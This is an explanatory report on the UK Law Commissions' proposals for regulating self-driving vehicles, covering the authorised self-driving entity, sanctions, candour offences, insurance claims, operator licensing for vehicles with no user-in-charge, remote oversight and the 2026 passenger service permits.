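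The Commissions made no recommendation on this. They expected the Vehicle Certification Agency to authorise vehicles and the Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency to monitor them, but wanted the Secretary of State to be able to reassign the work. Both agencies belong to the Department for Transport and act in the Secretary of State's name, so dividing the work between them would offer limited protection against political pressure. A separate collision investigation unit, like those for aviation and rail, would be a more independent check, and 67 of 82 respondents supported creating one.

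### From ADSE to ASDE

The scheme needs a company to take over much of the driver's responsibility. The first and third consultation papers called this company the automated driving system entity, or ADSE. Respondents objected to the name, arguing that nobody can judge a driving system's safety apart from the vehicle. Five AI explained that moving a sensor changes what the system can detect, and that small adjustments to the controls change how the vehicle handles. Assuring Autonomy, a safety research programme, said that putting an approved system on an approved vehicle does not produce an approved combination.

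The Commissions changed the scheme and renamed the responsible body the authorised self-driving entity (ASDE), a name the 2024 Act keeps. The ASDE answers for the whole vehicle. It may be a manufacturer, a software developer or a partnership, so developers who convert other companies' cars can qualify, but it must have been closely involved in assessing safety. It must also be of good repute and have enough money to pay penalties and organise a recall. After smaller developers complained that the financial requirement could exclude them, the Commissions accepted that insurance might be enough in place of cash reserves.

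### Sanctions in place of prosecution

If an automated vehicle broke a traffic rule, the Commissions wanted companies and regulators to find out what had gone wrong and prevent it from happening again. They did not want the ASDE prosecuted just because a human driver would have been. Criminal proceedings are slow, expensive and uncertain, and a company that fears conviction has less reason to be open. In the first consultation, 84 of 101 respondents agreed that the police should refer such cases to a regulator, and six disagreed.

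Penalties would not be automatic either. A driver who stops in a box junction may simply receive a £130 fine, but if an automated vehicle stopped there, the regulator would first ask the ASDE why, then choose from the following sanctions.

| Sanction | Use |
|---|---|
| Informal or formal warning | Usually the first response, with the threat of something stronger behind it |
| Civil penalty | A payment, up to a maximum set by ministers |
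| Redress order | Compensation for wider harm, such as delays to bus passengers when vehicles keep misusing bus lanes |
| Compliance order | An instruction to correct a problem; for technical faults it specifies the result and leaves the method to the company |
| Suspension of authorisation | Quick action in the most serious cases |
| Recommendation to withdraw authorisation | A last resort, on which the authorisation authority decides |
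| Recommendation of a restorative conference | A meeting between senior managers and the victim or family |

In the third consultation, 58 of 68 respondents supported the whole list of sanctions. Cycling UK had worried about deterrence, which depends largely on the size of the penalties. The Commissions left the maximum to the government, but mentioned data protection law as one model, where fines can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. Suspension could hurt a company more than a fine of that size, since its vehicles could no longer drive themselves. The 2024 Act provides for monetary penalties, compliance and redress notices, and the suspension or withdrawal of authorisation.

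### When silence becomes a crime

All of this depends on information that the company has and the regulator lacks. A developer could suppress bad test results, or install a device that made the vehicle behave better in tests than on the road. The Commissions wanted criminal law to deal with such deception.

In 2018, most respondents wanted a review of corporate offences. That review found gaps in the existing law, particularly where nobody had died, and by December 2020 it had led to a proposal for specific offences of misleading the regulator. Of 73 respondents, 49 agreed and only one, the developer Oxbotica, rejected the proposal outright.

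Under this "duty of candour", an ASDE commits an offence if it withholds safety-relevant information, or gives false or misleading information, when it applies for authorisation or answers a regulator's request. The same rule covers licensed operators. The company has a "due diligence" defence if it can show that it more likely than not took proper care to prevent the failure. The motor manufacturers' society wanted prosecutors to have to disprove the defence beyond reasonable doubt, as they must under medicines law. The Commissions refused because only the company would know what precautions it had taken.

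Some lawyers also wanted a continuing duty to volunteer new information. The Commissions thought it would be too hard to say when a suspicion had become knowledge that a company must disclose. Instead, the regulator would question companies at regular intervals and include open questions about any other safety concerns. This is workable, but a company that discovers a fault the day after answering commits no candour offence by keeping quiet until the next request. The conditions of its authorisation might still require it to report the fault.

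The 2020 proposal would have exposed directors and similar officers to prosecution for consent, connivance or neglect. Developers said this would make the wrong people liable. A finance director, they argued, might know nothing about safety, and Wayve pointed out that some of its most senior people were technical leads who managed nobody. The final version requires a named senior person to sign the safety case. If the company commits an offence, that person is also guilty unless they can prove due diligence. Other senior managers, including those who run the safety process, are guilty only if they consented to the deception or deliberately ignored it.

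Junior staff face no new offence. Fraud law already covers an employee who lies for gain, and the Commissions thought it too harsh to punish people who kept quiet for fear of losing their jobs.

The offence is aggravated if the deception related to an increased risk of a type of incident, and an incident of that type caused death or serious injury. The Commissions imagined a company that hid two tests in which its sensors had performed badly at night, one with a cyclist and one with a pedestrian. If the same weakness then made a vehicle hit a tree in the dark, killing the people inside, the aggravated offence would apply. It would not apply to a death in daylight, even though the company might never have obtained authorisation if it had disclosed the tests.

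Mobileye and Five AI objected to basing the charge on an outcome that may result from bad luck. The Bar Council conceded that doing so was irrational but thought it part of people's moral sense. The Commissions also had a practical concern that, without the aggravated offence, a death would create pressure to bring manslaughter charges, which leave far more for a jury to decide. The 2024 Act creates both the basic and the aggravated offences.

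### A red light and an injured cyclist

Suppose an authorised car runs a red light while driving itself and seriously injures a cyclist. Under the joint report's scheme, the police would first have to establish whether the person in the driving seat or the system was driving.

The car's records should show whether it was driving itself when a collision happened, but only if they include its location. The UN rules on lane keeping systems require a record of when the system switches on or off, issues a transition demand or detects a collision, but not of where. The car might not detect a collision with something as light as a bicycle, and witnesses are unlikely to know the time precisely enough to match it to the record. The Commissions therefore made storing location data a condition of authorisation, with safeguards for privacy.

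If the system was engaged, the user-in-charge would not be liable for running the light. The police would pass the case to the in-use regulator, which would ask the ASDE for an explanation. The police could not get a search warrant because the user had committed no offence, so the Commissions recommended letting the regulator apply for one itself. If the car had misread a temporary signal, for example, the regulator could impose a civil penalty and order the ASDE to make its vehicles recognise such signals. It could suspend the feature in the meantime. The independent unit might also investigate, to learn lessons rather than assign blame.

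The cyclist would claim from the car's insurer under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, without having to prove that the company was at fault. The insurer could still reduce the payment if the cyclist was partly to blame, for example by riding without lights. To work out the reduction, the court must treat the claim as if it were against somebody else and the insurer as if it were at fault because of what the car did. The Act also leaves open what it means for an automated vehicle to "cause" an accident. For example, it is unclear whether an automated vehicle that stops unexpectedly causes the accident if a third car runs into the car behind it.

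The Commissions judged these rules "good enough for now", and 38 of 58 respondents agreed that a review should wait for practical experience. Some claimants' lawyers feared that victims would have to fund long court battles to settle the meaning of the Act. That concern is reasonable, though the problem would probably not arise in the red light case. Uninsured vehicles were a more obvious gap. The Motor Insurers' Bureau normally pays victims of uninsured drivers, but its agreements depend on a claim against a driver, and here there would be no driver to claim against. All respondents wanted the government to fix this.

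The insurer would need the car's data too, and the cyclist might not claim for years. The UN rules are based on storage for about six months. The Commissions recommended 39 months, which is the usual three-year limit for claims plus three months to find the records. They considered this a modest burden because it meant keeping a text file with around 5,000 entries a year. But an injured child in England or Wales can wait until 21 to claim, by which time the company may have deleted the record. Companies would also have a legal duty to give insurers the data they need to decide claims, partly so that manufacturers could not steer customers towards a favoured insurer.

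After paying the cyclist, the insurer could try to recover the money from the manufacturer. But product liability law dates from the 1980s, and it is uncertain how far it covers software sent to a car over the air. This is one reason the Commissions wanted the government to review that law.

Now suppose the company had known before authorisation that its cars sometimes missed red lights, and had left those tests out of its safety case. The company, the person who signed the safety case and any senior manager who knowingly allowed the omission could all face prosecution. Because the cyclist's serious injury came from the type of incident the company had concealed, the charge could be the aggravated offence. The cyclist's claim would stay the same, and the insurer would still have to pay it.

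## Passenger services and vehicles with nobody in charge on board

Robotaxis, and private cars that drive home empty after dropping off their owners, have no user-in-charge to move them if they stop in a bad place or to look after their insurance and condition. The Commissions devoted their second consultation, in October 2019, to these vehicles. Their proposals for them changed more over the next two years than any other part of the scheme.

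### Laws written around a driver

British law divides hired road transport into taxis, private hire vehicles and public service vehicles. Taxis may pick people up in the street, and private hire vehicles (minicabs) must be booked in advance. Public service vehicles are mostly buses and coaches. They either can carry more than eight passengers or carry fewer who pay separate fares.

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission explained in their joint report that all these rules assume somebody is driving. Taxi law in England and Wales licenses the driver and the vehicle, but not the company. Only an "operator" can commit the offence of running a bus without a licence, and the statute defines the operator as the driver or the person the driver works for. A company with no drivers might therefore run buses without a licence. A company whose pods waited outside a station for instant bookings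 might need a taxi licence that it could not get without a driver. More than 300 local authorities license taxis and minicabs, so a company might also seek a licence from the one with the lowest standards and then work elsewhere.

The Commissions did not think driverless services could fit into these categories. In their second paper, they proposed a separate national licence for what they called highly automated road passenger services, or HARPS. A business would need the licence if it carried passengers for hire or reward, on a road, in a highly automated vehicle with no driver or user-in-charge.

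The conditions came from bus licensing. An operator would need a good reputation, enough money, a base in Great Britain and a competent transport manager. It would have to insure, maintain and supervise its vehicles, report accidents and take reasonable steps to protect passengers from assault and harassment.

The Commissions also wanted these services to improve transport overall. Drivers account for 40% to 50% of the cost of running a taxi or minicab, so driverless rides might be cheap enough to persuade people to give up cars that spend 96% of their time parked. But where parking costs more than driving, the vehicles might circle empty between bookings. The Commissions suggested charging HARPS by the mile and limiting how many vehicles each operator could introduce in an area during the first few years. They opposed a permanent cap on total numbers because it would protect the companies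 that entered the market first.

### What respondents accepted and what they did not

The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission published these results in their May 2020 summary of the responses.

| Proposal in the second paper | Agreed |
|---|---|
| National basic safety standards | 95% |
| A single national operator licence | 89% |
| Broad duties in legislation, with detail in guidance | 87% |
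| Equality Act duties for HARPS operators | 83% |
| The definition of a HARPS operator | 79% |
| Licence conditions such as good repute and competence | 77% |
| Partnerships between operators and transport authorities | 74% |
| A power to make private owners use a licensed provider | 73% |
| Responsibility for a private vehicle falls on its keeper | 68% |
| Exclusive use for at least six months counts as private | 53% |
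| Bus rules for larger vehicles that charge separate fares | About half |

Respondents largely agreed on safety. Disability groups all supported national licensing because they wanted consistent standards and enforcement. The BVRLA, the trade body for vehicle rental and leasing companies, was more doubtful and asked how anyone could guarantee safety when nobody took the role of driver.

Local control was more divisive. Many respondents wanted local authorities to have a say in how many vehicles operated and where. In the third consultation, Transport for London asked for power to manage numbers, and Transport for Greater Manchester thought local government should be able to add its own criteria and withdraw licences. Some respondents were interested in road pricing, but many objected to charging driverless services and not other traffic. The Commissions eventually made no recommendation on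 road pricing because the government had no general plan for replacing fuel duty.

Respondents also disagreed about who should run the licensing scheme. The Law Commission's *Responses to consultation show future for self-driving passenger vehicles* reports that some wanted a new agency and others preferred an existing one, such as the Traffic Commissioners, who license bus and lorry operators. When the Commissions asked again in the third consultation, 17 of 50 respondents, including the bus companies FirstGroup and Stagecoach, chose the Traffic Commissioners. Supporters said existing operators would then deal with only one body. Wayve doubted that the Traffic Commissioners had the technical knowledge and preferred the regulator for vehicles in use. The joint report gives the job to the Secretary of State for Transport, with a power to allocate it. This avoids the choice but lets the arrangement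 change as licensing becomes more routine.

### From passenger services to every empty vehicle

The scheme proposed in 2019 depended on distinguishing passenger services from private cars. The keeper of a privately owned vehicle would be responsible for insuring it, keeping it roadworthy, updating its software and removing it if it blocked the road. A company that supplied a vehicle would need a HARPS licence unless the customer had exclusive use of it for at least six months.

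Many respondents thought the six-month period arbitrary and "exclusive use" unclear. They also asked about owners who lend their cars to strangers through a website, which could go well beyond a favour to a friend without amounting to a business. Freight was not covered either, although a van with nobody on board can block a road just as a taxi can. Many doubted that private individuals could protect a car against hackers, however long the lease.

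Several respondents suggested reversing the approach so that everyone who ran a vehicle with no user-in-charge (NUIC) would need a licensed operator, with lighter obligations for private vehicles. The Commissions called this "HARPS-minus". The third paper adopted the idea, dropping HARPS as the basis of licensing and covering all NUIC vehicles, including taxis, private cars, delivery vans and snow ploughs.

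The Law Commissions' full analysis of the third consultation shows that 58 of 74 respondents agreed and four disagreed. HORIBA MIRA, a vehicle engineering company, welcomed the end of the "arbitrary six-month cut-off". Cycling UK would have preferred a single public body to operate all the vehicles, as Network Rail manages the railways.

The 2020 proposals set out two tiers of duties for operators. Under Tier 1, every operator would have to supervise, maintain and insure its vehicles, install safety-critical updates, protect the vehicles from cyberattack and report accidents. Tier 2 would add duties for particular uses, such as accessibility for passenger services. Of 76 respondents, 60 accepted all the Tier 1 duties, but some disputed the details. The motor manufacturers' society wanted operators and developers to share maintenance by contract, and Mobileye thought private owners could do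 ordinary maintenance themselves.

The joint report therefore replaced the fixed list with conditions written into each licence, and moved passenger duties into a separate permit. Removing drivers also raises questions about who loads a lorry and couples its trailer, but the Commissions left freight duties for later because they had never consulted on them.

### Oversight, assistance and remote driving

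In 2019 developers described two kinds of control room to the Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission. In one, staff would steer a vehicle remotely in an emergency. In the other, a vehicle in difficulty would send a request for help, and a member of staff would choose an option for it to carry out.

The second is remote assistance. SAE gives the example of a vehicle that stops because an object in its lane looks too big to drive over. An assistant sees through the cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the vehicle to proceed. The automated system still does the driving and must itself determine whether the path is safe. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes, and is legally a driver.

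The third paper treated all remote operation short of steering and braking as compatible with self-driving, even if staff had to monitor the vehicle. Of 70 respondents, 51 agreed with the paper's position on remote operation, but many objected to the part about monitoring. NFU Mutual, an insurer, found it counter-intuitive that a vehicle would not count as self-driving if someone had to watch the road from inside it, but would if that person had to watch from an office. The Commissions changed their position in the joint report, under which a vehicle that relies entirely on remote staff to watch the road and step in is being driven by a human.

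The Law Commissions also replaced "supervision" with "oversight" as the name for the operator's task, because Waymo and others pointed out that SAE uses "supervision" for a driver watching an assistance system. Oversight covers remote assistance and tasks such as dealing with breakdowns, talking to passengers and the police, and checking that a load is secure.

A remote assistant who is not driving can still cause harm, for example by telling a vehicle it can drive over a bag that turns out to contain concrete. Flat screens make distance hard to judge and can dull a person's sense of urgency, and an uneven video delay may be worse than a constant one. Staff also get bored. Air traffic controllers must have a half-hour break during or after every two hours of work, but nobody yet knew what breaks remote assistants would need or how many vehicles one person could oversee. That number would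 have to allow for surges in demand, since a flash flood could leave much of a fleet needing help at once.

German law puts much of this responsibility on an individual "technical supervisor", who must be a qualified engineer or technician. The Commissions chose to regulate the company instead. They recommended no new offence for assistants because such an offence could be used to blame tired or badly equipped staff for their employer's failings. Regulating the company is the better choice because so much depends on staffing levels and equipment.

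To get a licence, a company would have to run its operation from Great Britain, where regulators could inspect it. It would also have to submit a safety case covering its network connections, training and rest breaks. The Commissions dropped the requirement for a transport manager's exam, because no exam existed for this work, and instead required a documented safety management system. The first licences would last five years.

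The licensing scheme would not cover companies that relied purely on remote driving. Remote driving was legal, even from abroad, and the Commissions could only urge the Department for Transport to consider licensing it too.

### Four ways to run a driverless vehicle

The Commissions tested their licence on four business models. In the simplest, the company that obtained authorisation for the vehicle (the ASDE) also operates it. The Commissions expected the first robotaxi services to work this way. The company can submit one safety case for both roles, and the regulator need not work out whether a problem was caused by bad software or by bad advice from the control room.

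In another model, an ASDE supplies delivery pods to a separate operator. Transport for West Midlands and several law firms feared gaps in responsibility between the two, for example if they disputed whether an update was faulty or badly installed. The Commissions still wanted to allow the split, because otherwise a few developers might control every driverless service. To close these gaps, they proposed requiring the ASDE to specify how its vehicles must be run and the operator to show how it would comply.

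A third model is automated valet parking in a public car park. The licensed operator might have staff on site, and the car's user would remain responsible for insurance and roadworthiness.

The privately owned car is the hardest case. Suppose a man too frail to drive owns a car that takes him to hospital and then, while returning home empty, stops at roadworks it cannot get past. The 2019 proposals would have made him responsible, as the keeper, for clearing it from the road. Under the joint report, a licensed operator must oversee the journey. A remote assistant can then give the car a path around the roadworks, and the operator must deal with any breakdown. The owner commits an offence if he sends the car home without arranging an operator.

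KPMG thought that owners should be able to supervise and maintain their vehicles themselves, and warned that compulsory payments to an operator could make the vehicles too expensive for some people to afford. Mobileye wanted owning such a car to feel like owning any other. The Commissions replied that many owners would be people who could not drive because of age or disability, and might be badly placed to take on technical duties. That is a good reason to require remote oversight, but a weaker reason to make owners buy insurance through an operator.

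The third paper proposed a power to transfer duties to owners as the technology matured, which 45 of 71 respondents supported. The joint report relies on the licence terms instead, so a regulator could leave insurance with the owner from the start. An owner would still depend on the operator staying in business, because if it closed and no other company would oversee that model, the car could not legally drive home alone.

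### The interim passenger permit

The Commissions wanted companies to need a permit as well as an operator's licence to carry the public. They wanted the permit to be temporary because they thought they knew too little to write lasting rules.

In 2019 the Law Commissions proposed that operators should protect passengers from one another, but respondents disagreed about whether a company could be responsible for an assault in a vehicle with no staff. Many thought that CCTV could not replace a human presence. Doors were another difficulty. Trains on London's Docklands Light Railway run automatically but still carry attendants to operate the doors.

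There was also little evidence on accessibility. In England in 2019, adults with mobility difficulties made an average of 21 taxi or minicab trips each, against 11 for the whole population. Cheaper services could help them a great deal, but many of them rely on a driver to walk them from their front door to the car. Guide Dogs, a charity for people with sight loss, noted that a driverless car cannot refuse a passenger because of an assistance dog, as some drivers do. But the car would need some way to let a blind passenger know where it had stopped.

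The interim permit would exempt a service from taxi, private hire and bus law for a fixed period, which the Commissions suggested limiting to three years. Operators could charge fares, partly to show what people were willing to pay. They would have to report publicly each year on how they had protected passengers and served older and disabled people.

Local authorities would keep a veto over some services. A service resembling a taxi or minicab would need the consent of every licensing authority in whose area it ran, so a company could not use one lenient council's consent to operate in other areas. A bus-like service would need consent only where a public body controls the bus network through franchising, as in London. Elsewhere the operator would consult the local transport authority. Ministers could also set permit conditions limiting the number of vehicles, the area or the hours, which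 kept some of the 2019 ideas about congestion.

An accessibility panel would have to agree that each service was likely to improve knowledge of how to carry older and disabled people. Of 63 respondents to the third consultation, 53 supported a panel. FirstGroup said a government committee already did this work. HORIBA MIRA feared that strict accessibility rules would delay vehicles that might save lives, and wanted a voluntary code at first. Wayve and P3 Mobility, a transport company, argued for judging accessibility across a whole fleet, so that a passenger who needed help could get a vehicle with an assistant on board. The Commissions included industry representatives in the proposed panel and left national standards until there was some evidence from the permits.

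### Permits in 2026

The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets ministers create the operator licence by regulations, and Part 5 turns the interim permit into a permit for "automated passenger services". The Act keeps the consent rule for taxi-like services. Government guidance, *Automated passenger service permits* (2026), applies the rule to each licensing authority in whose area the service may run.

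Lightwood (2026) announced the detailed regulations on 23 April in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme*. In May, the House of Lords committee that examines secondary legislation drew them to the special attention of the House (UK Parliament, *Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations 2026*, 2026). The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency runs the scheme for all types of service in England, but only for bus-like services in Scotland and Wales, according to the law firm Burges Salmon's note *The new GB self driving pilot scheme*. Taxi and private hire law is devolved in both nations.

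Permits can last up to five years, longer than the Commissions suggested, although the first pilots will get about 12 to 18 months, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Department for Transport adopted Automated Vehicles (Permits for Automated Passenger Services) Regulations*. The government is also setting up an accessibility panel. According to Beyond the Vote's (2026) summary of a ministerial letter, the panel's role is to inform guidance. This is a smaller role than the Commissions recommended, which would have given the panel a say over each application.

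The government designed the permits so that pilots could start before the general authorisation and licensing scheme, either with a safety driver or in a vehicle listed as self-driving under the 2018 Act. For now, the permit process therefore has to cover matters the Commissions meant for the operator's licence. Uber and Wayve's London service does not need a permit yet, because its cars still have drivers.
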